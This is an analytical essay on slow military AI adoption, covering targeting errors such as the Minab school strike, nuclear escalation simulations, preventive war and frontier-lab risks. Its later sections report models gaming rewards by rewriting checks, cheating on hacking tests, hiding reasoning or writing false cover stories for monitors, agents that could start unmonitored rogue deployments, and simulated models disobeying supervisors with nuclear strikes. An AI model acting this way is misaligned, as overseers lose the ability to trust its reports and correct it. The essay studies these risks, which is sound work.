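Early fielding is reasonable for a cheap drone with a human pilot. In most failures, the unit loses a few hundred dollars and misses a target. The pilot sees the failure at once, and the unit can try another model the next day. Use at the front also tests the drone against real jamming and camouflage, which peacetime tests often lack. A country fighting for survival also loses lives by waiting, so early fielding can be the safer choice even when some drones fail.

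The method is less suitable for systems that choose targets, because software that picks the wrong house may appear to have worked, whereas a drone that falls out of the sky has obviously failed. Sullivan adds that when foreign companies test weapons in Ukraine, failures harm Ukrainian soldiers and civilians. Ukrainian manufacturers are also cautious about automatic targeting. One told Air Force Times that the technology finds less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged, and the companies the newspaper interviewed want people to keep control of the final strike.

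### Approval at high speed

Human approval is meant to catch the faults that testing misses, but reviewers need time to find them. Israel's use of AI in Gaza is the best-known example of how little time they may get. Tools called Lavender and Habsora raised the number of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day. An investigation by +972 Magazine, which Kane and Chaudhry cite, reported that Lavender marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants and that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision to kill. Officers estimated that the system was wrong 10% of the time, which would mean it wrongly marked about 3,700 people.

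The Israeli military disputes parts of this account, and the true error rate is unknown. Sullivan explains that it may stay unknown, both because of secrecy and because even the army often can't establish afterwards who was in a building. The evidence that targets increased is stronger than the evidence for any accuracy figure.

More accurate tools can still lead to many more accidents if a force also strikes many more targets. A force that picks 50 targets a year and gets one in five wrong makes 10 mistakes a year. If it picks 100 a day and gets one in a hundred wrong, it makes 365 a year.

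American doctrine requires staff to positively identify a target, estimate civilian harm and get a legal review before a commander approves a strike. US intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 "high-quality" targeting decisions an hour with Maven. If 100 people shared that work, each would have six minutes per target. That might be enough to confirm that a missile launcher is at the location the computer gives, but it is very little time to find out that a building on an old list is now used for something else.

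### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, US missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports at least 157 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, and other counts range from 150 to 175. Many people suspected that AI had played a role in the strike because US forces were using Maven and Claude to choose targets.

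Early accounts of the deadly school strike in Iran blamed people rather than AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. In August, Kane and Chaudhry still saw no sign of a discrete AI error and blamed outdated intelligence and disconnected databases.

The most recent findings come from a Bloomberg investigation in September, which cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises it in a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration. The headline goes further than the findings, which describe several failures:

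- US databases had listed the site as part of a military compound for years, although walls separated the school from the base by 2017 and a 2018 satellite image showed playground markings. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main database.
- The Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%. The team at Central Command, which ran the war, had gone from ten people to one, and no civilian harm official reviewed the site.
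- Maven reduced the work of preparing target lists for the first day's strikes from hours to minutes, and some staff expected it to flag out-of-date intelligence. It did not flag the school.

AI reportedly played a part, but the Pentagon has not confirmed this. Officials described overreliance on Maven as one cause among several. There is no public evidence that an AI system mistook the school for a military building or chose it without human involvement, and the false information came from an old database. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault. In September, the Pentagon said the incident was still under investigation, and it had not published any findings, although a US official told Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit.

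Minab fits the pattern of a battlefield accident even if the software worked as designed. The data was faulty, and in the rush to strike on the first day, neither people nor software caught the fault. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that former officials hold a similar view of the whole campaign. They say the AI systems mostly worked as programmed, but the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

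Slower adoption of Maven would probably have meant fewer strikes on the first day and more time for each, so someone might have looked at a recent photograph of the school. But the main database would still have been wrong, and slow adoption may even have contributed to that error. The Decoder, drawing on a Los Angeles Times report, describes a delayed move between two intelligence databases and an analyst's note that targeteers missed. An armed force can be quick to adopt a tool that speeds up strikes but slow to adopt one that corrects its maps, which is more dangerous than being slow to adopt both.

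### Faults that appear only in use

The usual objection to waiting is that it only postpones accidents, because some faults appear only when soldiers use a system in war. The Fire Scout's accidents support this, since they came after years of assessment. Waiting for a better version doesn't fully solve the problem either. Steckler describes a "seesaw effect", in which fixing one fault creates another. For example, when engineers trained self-driving cars on data from crashes, the cars learned to swerve so sharply that they crashed more. THAAD failed tests after software upgrades as late as 2020.

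No amount of waiting or testing will find every fault, as the objection says, but a force doesn't have to field a system everywhere at once. It can give the system to a few units first, on tasks where mistakes do little harm and are easy to see, and expand its use as it finds faults. The Fire Scout's accidents happened during limited fielding of an aircraft with no crew on board, so the Navy could ground it with little disruption to its operations. If the Navy had already replaced its crewed helicopters with Fire Scouts, the same faults would have done far more damage.

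Learning from use also requires someone to record what went wrong. Kane and Chaudhry write that no one can say how many of Maven's identifications in Iran were correct. Without that record, commanders can use a system for years and learn little about its errors. Palantir did learn something from Minab, and afterwards enabled Maven to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people had missed. Testers could have found the same gap before the war by feeding Maven out-of-date entries and seeing whether anyone noticed.

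### Could better targeting spare civilians?

Delay could also do harm if AI would make fewer mistakes than the people it assists. Sullivan cites military researchers who traced about half of the incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification, often because analysts saw what they expected to see. In August 2021, a US strike in Afghanistan killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after a misidentification that the United States called a "tragic mistake", according to Lawfare. Some targeting experts think automatically comparing targeting entries with public services such as Google Maps could flag suspicious ones for a person to check. Such a check might have saved the children in Minab, and similar errors can get through while its adoption is delayed.

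This is a good argument for adopting AI that checks targets, but a weaker one for AI that produces them. A checking tool helps people catch errors without adding strikes, and a false alarm usually takes up only a few minutes of an analyst's time. A tool that produces targets increases the number of strikes, so it has to be much more accurate than people to make civilians safer overall. The public evidence does not show that these tools are. In the 2024 evaluation in which Maven did worse than human analysts, its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Maven may have improved a lot since then, but the Pentagon has published no newer comparison.

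The benefit also depends on whether the people who did the checking stay. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon report on the department's centre for protecting civilians, which lost most of its staff and scrapped a database of records while developing an AI assistant to speed up its work. An assistant could help ten experienced people review more targets, but it is much less likely to make up for nine of them leaving, especially if the records that would reveal its mistakes are gone too.

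## Does slow adoption reduce the risk of escalation and war?

AI could help cause a war in two ways. Armed forces might field systems that misread a crisis or speed it up, leading to escalation (an increase in the violence or scope of a crisis or war, whether or not anyone intends it). A government might also attack first because it fears that a rival's frontier lab will soon give that rival a decisive lead. Slow adoption delays the danger from fielded systems but does less to reduce this fear, because leaders can act on a forecast before any military has used the technology.

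### How fielded AI could escalate a crisis

Armed forces want AI partly because it could let them act faster than an enemy can respond. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, explains how that speed could put pressure on leaders with nuclear weapons. If they think they could lose a conventional war before they can make a reasoned decision, they may prepare to launch as soon as sensors report an incoming attack, or authorize local commanders in advance to fire. Time pressure also makes people rely on intuition rather than deliberation.

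Automated systems could also react to each other faster than people can intervene. Suppose two navies program their patrol drones to fire if another craft's radar locks on to them. One false lock-on could start an exchange of fire before either government knew about it, even though every drone had followed its instructions. Each government would then have to decide, with little information, whether the other had meant to attack.

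Leaving a person in charge doesn't remove the danger if that person is under stress and poorly prepared. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with the Aegis air defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 civilians. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, notes that Aegis worked as designed but its operators misread ambiguous signals. Kreps also notes that NATO members apply different confidence thresholds to their AI systems, so one ally might fire on a recommendation that another would send to a person for review. In a crisis, the ally with the lowest threshold could draw the others into a conflict.

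### Language models in simulated crises

A language model could contribute to escalation just by giving bad advice. Researchers study this by having models play national leaders in fictional crises. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, letting them negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, report that all five escalated early on, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. Peaceful actions were more common, but most models occasionally chose violent or nuclear ones. In 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, some of which disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes.

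These models are now out of date. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate simulation in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of nuclear-armed superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither side could see the other's choice as it was being made. Occasionally the game replaced an action with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew.

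The taboo against using nuclear weapons did not restrain the models, although strategic nuclear attacks were rare. Opponents responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying. Under acute pressure the models sometimes reduced violence, but none gave way or withdrew.

Deadlines changed the models' behaviour. Claude won all its open-ended games against the other models but only a third of those with a deadline. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with a deadline. Payne describes one model as apparently passive in open-ended crises but willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat. A defence ministry that had tested that model only in open-ended crises would have judged it much safer than it was.

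Even the language of the prompt can matter. Touchent tested nine models for *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026). Each model read the same nine rounds of history between two fictional countries, then chose a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 meant a nuclear launch. Some models recommended a launch far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when Touchent asked directly about nuclear use, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A model's refusal to discuss a nuclear strike is therefore weak evidence of how it would advise someone who asked differently.

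*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) is designed to measure this instability. It runs each scenario repeatedly, shuffles the order of the possible answers, adds different framing sentences to otherwise identical scenarios, and uses real countries. It cites earlier work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just rerunning it, changed the models' decisions.

Simulations can show that a model's advice is unstable and what changes it, but not how likely AI is to start a war. In Touchent's game, only one country had nuclear weapons and launching them eliminated the opponent, so a strike carried no risk of the retaliation that deters real leaders. Each of Payne's games produced a winner, which may have given the models little reason to compromise. His samples were also small. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in every open-ended game and lost every game with a deadline, but they played only three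 games of each kind.

The models in these games also made the decisions themselves, whereas an armed force would more likely use a model to advise a person, who might reject its advice. Few of the studies compare models with people. In one that does, cited by Payne, Lamparth and colleagues gave a US–China crisis to language models and to national security experts, and the models were significantly more aggressive. This result is a good reason to test a model before a headquarters relies on it, but newer models may behave differently.

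### AI near nuclear command

Early-warning systems produce many false alarms. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports 1,152 moderately serious ones in the United States between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. In 1983 a Soviet system signalled an American missile attack, but Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly judged that it was a malfunction and reported it as one.

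The Soviet warning system did not use machine learning. A modern system that did could be harder to overrule, because a watch officer might trust it over their own judgement if it had been right for years. Since there is no large record of real nuclear attacks, developers would have to train it on simulated data, which might leave out whatever causes the next false alarm.

Armed forces have automated part of the response to an attack before. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that, by most accounts, would give local commanders the authority to launch if it detected a nuclear attack and got no reply from the General Staff. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service.

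AI could also make nuclear war more likely without being part of the launch system. Software that quickly analyses data from drones and undersea sensors might track the mobile launchers and submarines that a country relies on for retaliation. A government that expected to lose those weapons would have more reason to use them early in a crisis.

The United States plans to connect its nuclear command to a wider network that uses AI. Fujimoto and Benz describe Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a Pentagon strategy for sharing data between the services and analysing it faster. One of its five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. The plan does not give AI the power to launch nuclear weapons. In 2022 the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision on nuclear use, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden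 and Xi agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. But a president may still depend on information assembled by software when making that decision.

Military adoption of AI probably faces the most friction where escalation is at stake. Leaders want to control escalation themselves, and the difficulty of validating AI in critical systems is already a major obstacle to US military adoption. The danger makes armed forces cautious in nuclear command, whereas elsewhere they often resist a technology because it disrupts careers.

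That caution depends on how secure a government feels. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states confident in their second-strike capability (the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack) have the least reason to take risks with AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Friction could therefore fail to slow adoption in the countries whose leaders most fear a surprise attack.

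### What delay prevents

Slow adoption delays escalation from fielded AI, because an early-warning algorithm cannot mislead an officer who does not have it. It may also help a force avoid the early period of a technology's use, when users often expect too much of a new system and stop looking for its errors. A force that adopts later can learn from early users' experience, provided it studies the failures and does not just wait for the product to become popular.

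The delay may be short, however. Kreps writes that AI tools now reach the battlefield within months or even weeks of becoming technically feasible. India deployed Akashteer, an air defence system that uses AI, in 2024 before it had finished writing the procedures for using it. Units also adopt commercial tools without formal approval, so their commanders may not know which software is shaping their plans.

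Slow adoption protects better against AI that can launch weapons than against AI that gives advice. Connecting AI to nuclear forces would take years of engineering and political argument, but a staff officer can ask a chatbot for military options today. More than half of the Pentagon's personnel have already used its portal for commercial models. The simulations are most relevant to this advisory use, which needs no new weapon and little new doctrine.

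### Why a state might attack before it falls behind

In a preventive attack, a state attacks now because it fears a rival will be much stronger later. A simplified example shows how this could happen even if neither side wants war for its own sake.

Suppose countries A and B are in a dispute over something worth 100 to each, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each side. A has a 50% chance of winning today, so it expects 40 from fighting (50 − 10). A believes that AI will soon make B much stronger and cut A's chance to 20%. B would then expect 70 from a war (80 − 10) and would reject any deal that gave it less. A could get at most 30 by waiting, so it attacks now.

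Now suppose B's armed forces are slow to use AI, and A's chance of winning will fall only to 35%. B would expect 55 from a later war (65 − 10), so it would accept a deal that left A with 45. That is better than the 40 A expects from fighting now, so A waits. In this example, A attacks only if it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 20 percentage points, because the two sides' combined cost of war is 20.

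A war would leave both countries worse off than a lasting agreement. If B could guarantee that A would always get 45, A would have no reason to attack. But A knows that B could demand more once it was stronger, and A has no way to hold B to an agreement.

B's slow adoption of AI reassures A only if A believes B will be slow. Suppose A can't tell whether B will adopt AI quickly or slowly. If attacking is worth 40 to A, and waiting is worth 30 if B is quick and 45 if B is slow, A attacks once it thinks the chance that B will be quick is more than one in three. A might therefore attack even if B's armed forces are in fact very slow, because it overestimated how quickly they would adopt AI.

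*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In one chapter, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more to deterrence than its actual rate of progress. He expects armed forces and economies to need more than a few years to integrate AGI. China might be content for the United States to build AGI first if it expected to copy the technology and use it better. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control what an American company had built.

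If they do think this way, American friction makes China less likely to attack. But Hegseth's public drive for an "AI-first" force that gets new models within 30 days gives them a reason to change their minds. The same friction could make American leaders feel weaker and more nervous, especially if they share Horowitz's fear that China will adopt AI faster.

Friction also helps only if the rival needs its armed forces to use its lead. Mueller lists four advantages that enthusiasts expect from AGI: overwhelming military and cyber power, defences against a large nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating another country's politics. A missile defence system would need factories, bases and trained crews, so friction would delay it for years. A cyberattack might need only a small team with access to the model. Economic growth and political manipulation could happen without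 the armed forces, although growth would take time to change the balance of power.

### Could AI cancel nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear weapons change the calculation by making war far more destructive. Suppose war would do 60 worth of damage to each country in the example, rather than 10. A would expect a net loss of 10 from fighting now (50 − 60). Even if A were certain to lose a later war, it could hold out for a deal worth 60, because B would expect only 40 from fighting (100 − 60). A has no reason to attack as long as it expects to keep the ability to retaliate.

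James Fearon, writing in the same collection, doubts that AI could take that ability away. AI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a near-perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work, and no one could rehearse the whole operation under real conditions. The defender could also add decoys, which are much cheaper than the means to identify them.

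A defence would be even harder to build, because the attacker could go around it. Hypersonic missiles can change course in flight, and a government that feared its missiles would not get through could smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country. Fearon points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. If the far richer United States cannot safely invade North Korea now, an economic boom from AI would not let it conquer China.

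Fearon argues in part that friction would give rivals time to respond. An AI system might design a brilliant drone swarm, but people would still have to build factories, settle disputes between organisations and make thousands of decisions before an armed force could use it. Fearon accepts that rivals' responses, such as building more weapons or changing how they control them, could create new dangers, and that in an intense crisis each side might strike because it feared that the other was about to.

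Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat is not improbable just because it is hard to imagine. They say that people guessing whether superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could disarm a nuclear power are like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison shows how uncertain any forecast would be, but it gives no reason to expect that deterrence would fail. Fearon's obstacles are specific, so anyone who expects AI to overcome them should be able to suggest how.

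Their stronger reply is that false beliefs can also cause wars. AI is harder to count than missiles, and tests of its capabilities are imprecise, so two governments could each conclude they were ahead. Hidden cyberattacks could make this worse, because a state might enter a confrontation without knowing an enemy had already compromised its systems. Even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make leaders quick to fire.

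Rendall and colleagues nevertheless give several reasons why preventive war might not happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An attack might not destroy a rival's AI programme, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking another nuclear power over computer research that looked harmless. They think the danger would be greatest if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept Soviet missiles nearby. A race would also make Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, an even more dangerous source of conflict.

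### Deterrence by sabotage

A government that fears a rival's AI may look for a way to stop it without a nuclear war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. If the United States or China tried to gain total dominance through superintelligence, its rival would sabotage the project, and knowing this would deter both from trying. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

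The sabotage could become more severe in stages:

1. Spies collect information about the rival's AI project.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly damage its training runs, data or chips.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy those sites.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think a large AI project would be very hard to protect. Hypersonic missiles could destroy a data centre above ground, and building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and could cost several hundred billion dollars in all. Spies and hackers might still get in. They note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, which they see as a precedent for attacking a dangerous technology early.

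Slow military adoption offers little protection against this kind of conflict, because progress inside a lab provokes the attack. MAIM also includes a motive that the example of A and B leaves out. A government might sabotage a rival's project because it expected the rival to lose control of its AI, which could endanger every country. That danger would remain even if the rival's army were years away from using the model.

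MAIM would work only if each side could tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. Satellites can see a large data centre, but it may be impossible to know from outside whether its computers are serving customers or building a superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose inspections, possibly by AI systems that would report only whether a site was following the rules. They also want rivals to agree on what each level of sabotage means and to build data centres far from cities.

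Secrecy creates another difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues favor covert attacks partly because training runs are unpredictable, so the victim may mistake sabotage for an ordinary failure. But an attack that the victim doesn't notice can't deter it from trying again. If the victim notices but can't identify the attacker, it may blame the wrong country or, as Mueller points out, be unable to credibly threaten retaliation. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a project. If the attacks failed, a frightened government would have to choose between accepting the rival's lead and moving closer to war.

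### Would faster development be safer?

If uncertainty makes leaders attack, a long wait for advanced AI could itself be dangerous, as Kreps argues in a chapter of the collection on AGI. She compares the years before AGI to 1945–1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were unsure of each other's strength and intentions and went through repeated crises, including Berlin and Cuba. Faster and more open development would shorten that period. Governments might then use AGI to simulate a crisis and see how a rival would interpret a blockade or a troop movement.

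Kreps assumes that governments could follow each other's progress through published test results, the size of training runs and similar signs, so much of the benefit comes from openness. Fast development in secret could be worse than slow development, since a rival might suddenly discover a change in the balance of power as large as the one that makes A attack. Kreps accepts that an open country could lose out to a secretive one, and that leaders might trust a flawed simulation too much.

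Miles Brundage, in another chapter, expects speed to make a crisis more likely, because competition encourages developers to neglect safety and governments would have little time to agree on rules. Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. By October 2026, Rendall and colleagues reported that many experts expected AGI within a decade. A shorter wait for AGI leaves less time for confusion, but also for building the shared tests and simulations that Kreps's argument requires.

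On Kreps's reasoning, slow military adoption could raise or lower the risk of escalation. It lengthens the period in which a rival knows that a powerful model exists but has to guess how an army will use it. But rivals can often see military exercises, large purchases and new units more easily than a company's private research, so gradual adoption in the open could reassure them. A sudden secret programme would leave them to assume the worst.

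### Smaller wars

A war between smaller states, or between a great power and a weaker one, can reduce the friction that slows military adoption of AI far beyond the battlefield. Kempkey and colleagues describe Ukraine as a laboratory for military AI. Russia's Lancet attack drones carry Nvidia computers that recognise targets in the last part of their flight. Ukraine's Avengers software scans drone video and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. Combat has cut the time it takes to develop such systems from years to months.

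The lessons then spread to countries that are not fighting. China supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory. Iran has used experience from Ukraine to improve weapons it later gave to the Houthis and Hezbollah. Other governments have responded to the success of drones by spending more on autonomous weapons and on defences against them.

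Kempkey and colleagues suggest three ways this competition could lead to war between great powers. Leaders may conclude that new weapons favour whoever attacks first. Faster weapons may leave them less time to think in a crisis. Arms races are also more strongly associated with war when the countries are already rivals, as the United States and China are.

The evidence that military AI raises the risk of escalation and war is much weaker than the evidence that it is spreading. Cheap drones have inflicted very heavy losses on large armoured attacks in Ukraine, which suggests that they may help defenders and so discourage war. Much of the new spending might have happened anyway, and many arms races end without fighting. During the Cold War, the superpowers backed opposing sides in dozens of smaller wars without fighting each other directly. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that the effect on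 great-power war is plausible but uncertain, and possibly modest.

Smaller wars could still make preventive attack more tempting by leading governments to expect less friction in a rival's wartime adoption of AI. A government that has watched Ukraine speed up its drone approvals has reason to expect that even a rival that adopts AI slowly in peacetime would adopt it much faster once a war began.

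## Is the danger concentrated in frontier labs?

A frontier model can be dangerous inside the lab before any army can adopt it. Training may make the model misaligned, and the lab's staff may use it, sometimes to build its successor. Someone may try to steal it, and the lab may cut short the tests that would reveal its faults. Slow military adoption does very little to reduce these dangers. They make frontier labs a serious source of risk, but we don't know whether most of the risk lies there, because no one has measured the total.

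### How training can produce misalignment

Developers train frontier models partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. But a model can score well without doing the task properly. For example, if a programming task counts as finished when the software passes a set of checks, a model that rewrites the checks scores as well as one that fixes the software. In the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) explains that models get better at gaming their rewards as they become more capable, and that they may bypass safety restrictions to do it.

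A hypothetical example shows why this is hard to stop. Suppose a model can solve a task honestly 40% of the time, while a forbidden shortcut produces a passing result 90% of the time. If the lab catches a fifth of those shortcuts and gives them no reward, the shortcut still earns a reward 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8), so training favours it. The lab would have to catch more than 56% of shortcuts for honest work to be rewarded more often. On a harder task, which the model can solve honestly only 10% of the time, the threshold rises to 89%. Labs therefore need better detection as they train models on harder tasks, whose results are often harder to check.

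Labs monitor models partly by reading the reasoning the models write before they act. If a lab penalises reasoning that mentions a shortcut, a side effect is that training rewards models for taking the shortcut without mentioning it. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or written a false "cover story" for human monitors.

Waiting two years to buy a frontier lab's model gives an armed force no influence over the model's training. The developer chose the tasks and the scoring, and the finished model already has whatever habits they produced.

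AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, has found cheating in every model it has tested for it. In its tests of hacking skill, a model has to find a hidden piece of text in a simulated computer system while obeying rules about how it may do so. No one prompted the models to cheat. The Decoder gives these results for five of them:

| Model | Share of test runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
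| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The figure for GPT-5.4 comes from 475 runs. If the other models had about as many, chance alone could explain the differences between OpenAI's three models, so the table is not evidence that newer versions cheat less.

Breaking the rules of a hacking test is much milder than the misalignment that AI safety researchers fear most, since the model may only be trying to find the text. AISI also found that the models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and that their written reasoning often did not mention it, which is more worrying for anyone who has to supervise these systems.

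### Models that only the lab uses

Labs use their unreleased models as agents, for example to write code. In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and shared private information about how the company used and monitored AI.

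In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed whether these agents could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It considered what harmful actions the agents could take, whether they might attempt them, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected the robustness agents could achieve to "increase substantially in the coming months".

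This is a judgement about what the agents could have done, not what they did. It also depends on the companies' cooperation. Any of them could have left the project silently before approving the release of its information, so readers can't know whether another company joined and withdrew. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment.

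By November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, according to more than two dozen sources who described the internal debates to Mills. Some insiders think the problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Unreleased models have already caused serious security incidents, including a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. Mills's sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter, so the article is better evidence that the concern is serious than that it is widespread.

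Both companies have considered keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Armed forces would then have no access to them, and Hegseth's 30-day target would never apply, because it starts when a lab releases a model to the public. But the agents would still be running on the labs' computers. As an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The risk might even grow, because outside researchers and customers could no longer find the models' faults.

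### AI that speeds up AI research

AI systems that help build better AI systems could make all these dangers grow faster. METR tracks the skills this requires using the "time horizon". A model has a time horizon of two hours if it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025. They estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. If that continued, time horizons would grow 10- to 32-fold in the 12 to 18 months that the Pentagon's security certification can take.

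A 27-hour time horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for 27 hours or replace an experienced employee for that long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people who set the times were new to each task, as a freelancer would be, so someone who already knew the project might be much faster. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This is a reason to distrust the early part of the trend more than the recent part, since today's models are well past 30 minutes.

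Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR also looked directly at whether AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent 11 weeks at the company from August to October, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. They found that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on an index that combines many benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They tentatively guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

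The estimate depends heavily on the method. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from other developers lowers the figure to 1.4. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent harder real-world work. However, METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change.

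Readers can't check the most important evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed, because the acceleration becomes clear only when the data includes internal models. An armed force could therefore test every product it can buy and still not know how fast its supplier is moving.

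Faster research does not have to become runaway research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop with three steps:

1. A better model does more research work.
2. That work adds to the lab's total research effort, which also depends on computing power for experiments.
3. The extra effort produces a better model.

Progress would keep accelerating only if the loop were strong enough to overcome the limits on each step. Davidson takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power could still hold back the second step.

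Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expect that, unless labs deliberately slow down, in 2027 a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human researchers without AI. That forecast rests partly on an uncertain estimate from one company. If the true acceleration were 1.4-fold and AI had caused 80% of the increase, the speed-up due to AI would be only about 1.3-fold.

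AI may also speed up building models more than checking them. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is only one test, but it suggests that human evaluators could soon have more new models to check without much more help from AI.

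### Theft

A trained model is a large file of numbers called weights. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the lab's monitoring and retrain it to do things the lab trained it to refuse. The thief also avoids the enormous cost of training the model and pays only for the computers to run it.

Slow procurement in Washington would not slow a criminal group or rival army that stole a model this way. Keeping the model internal would not remove the danger, since thieves have the most to gain from a model that no one can buy. They could also take research methods, which are easier to steal than a finished model and might help a rival build its own.

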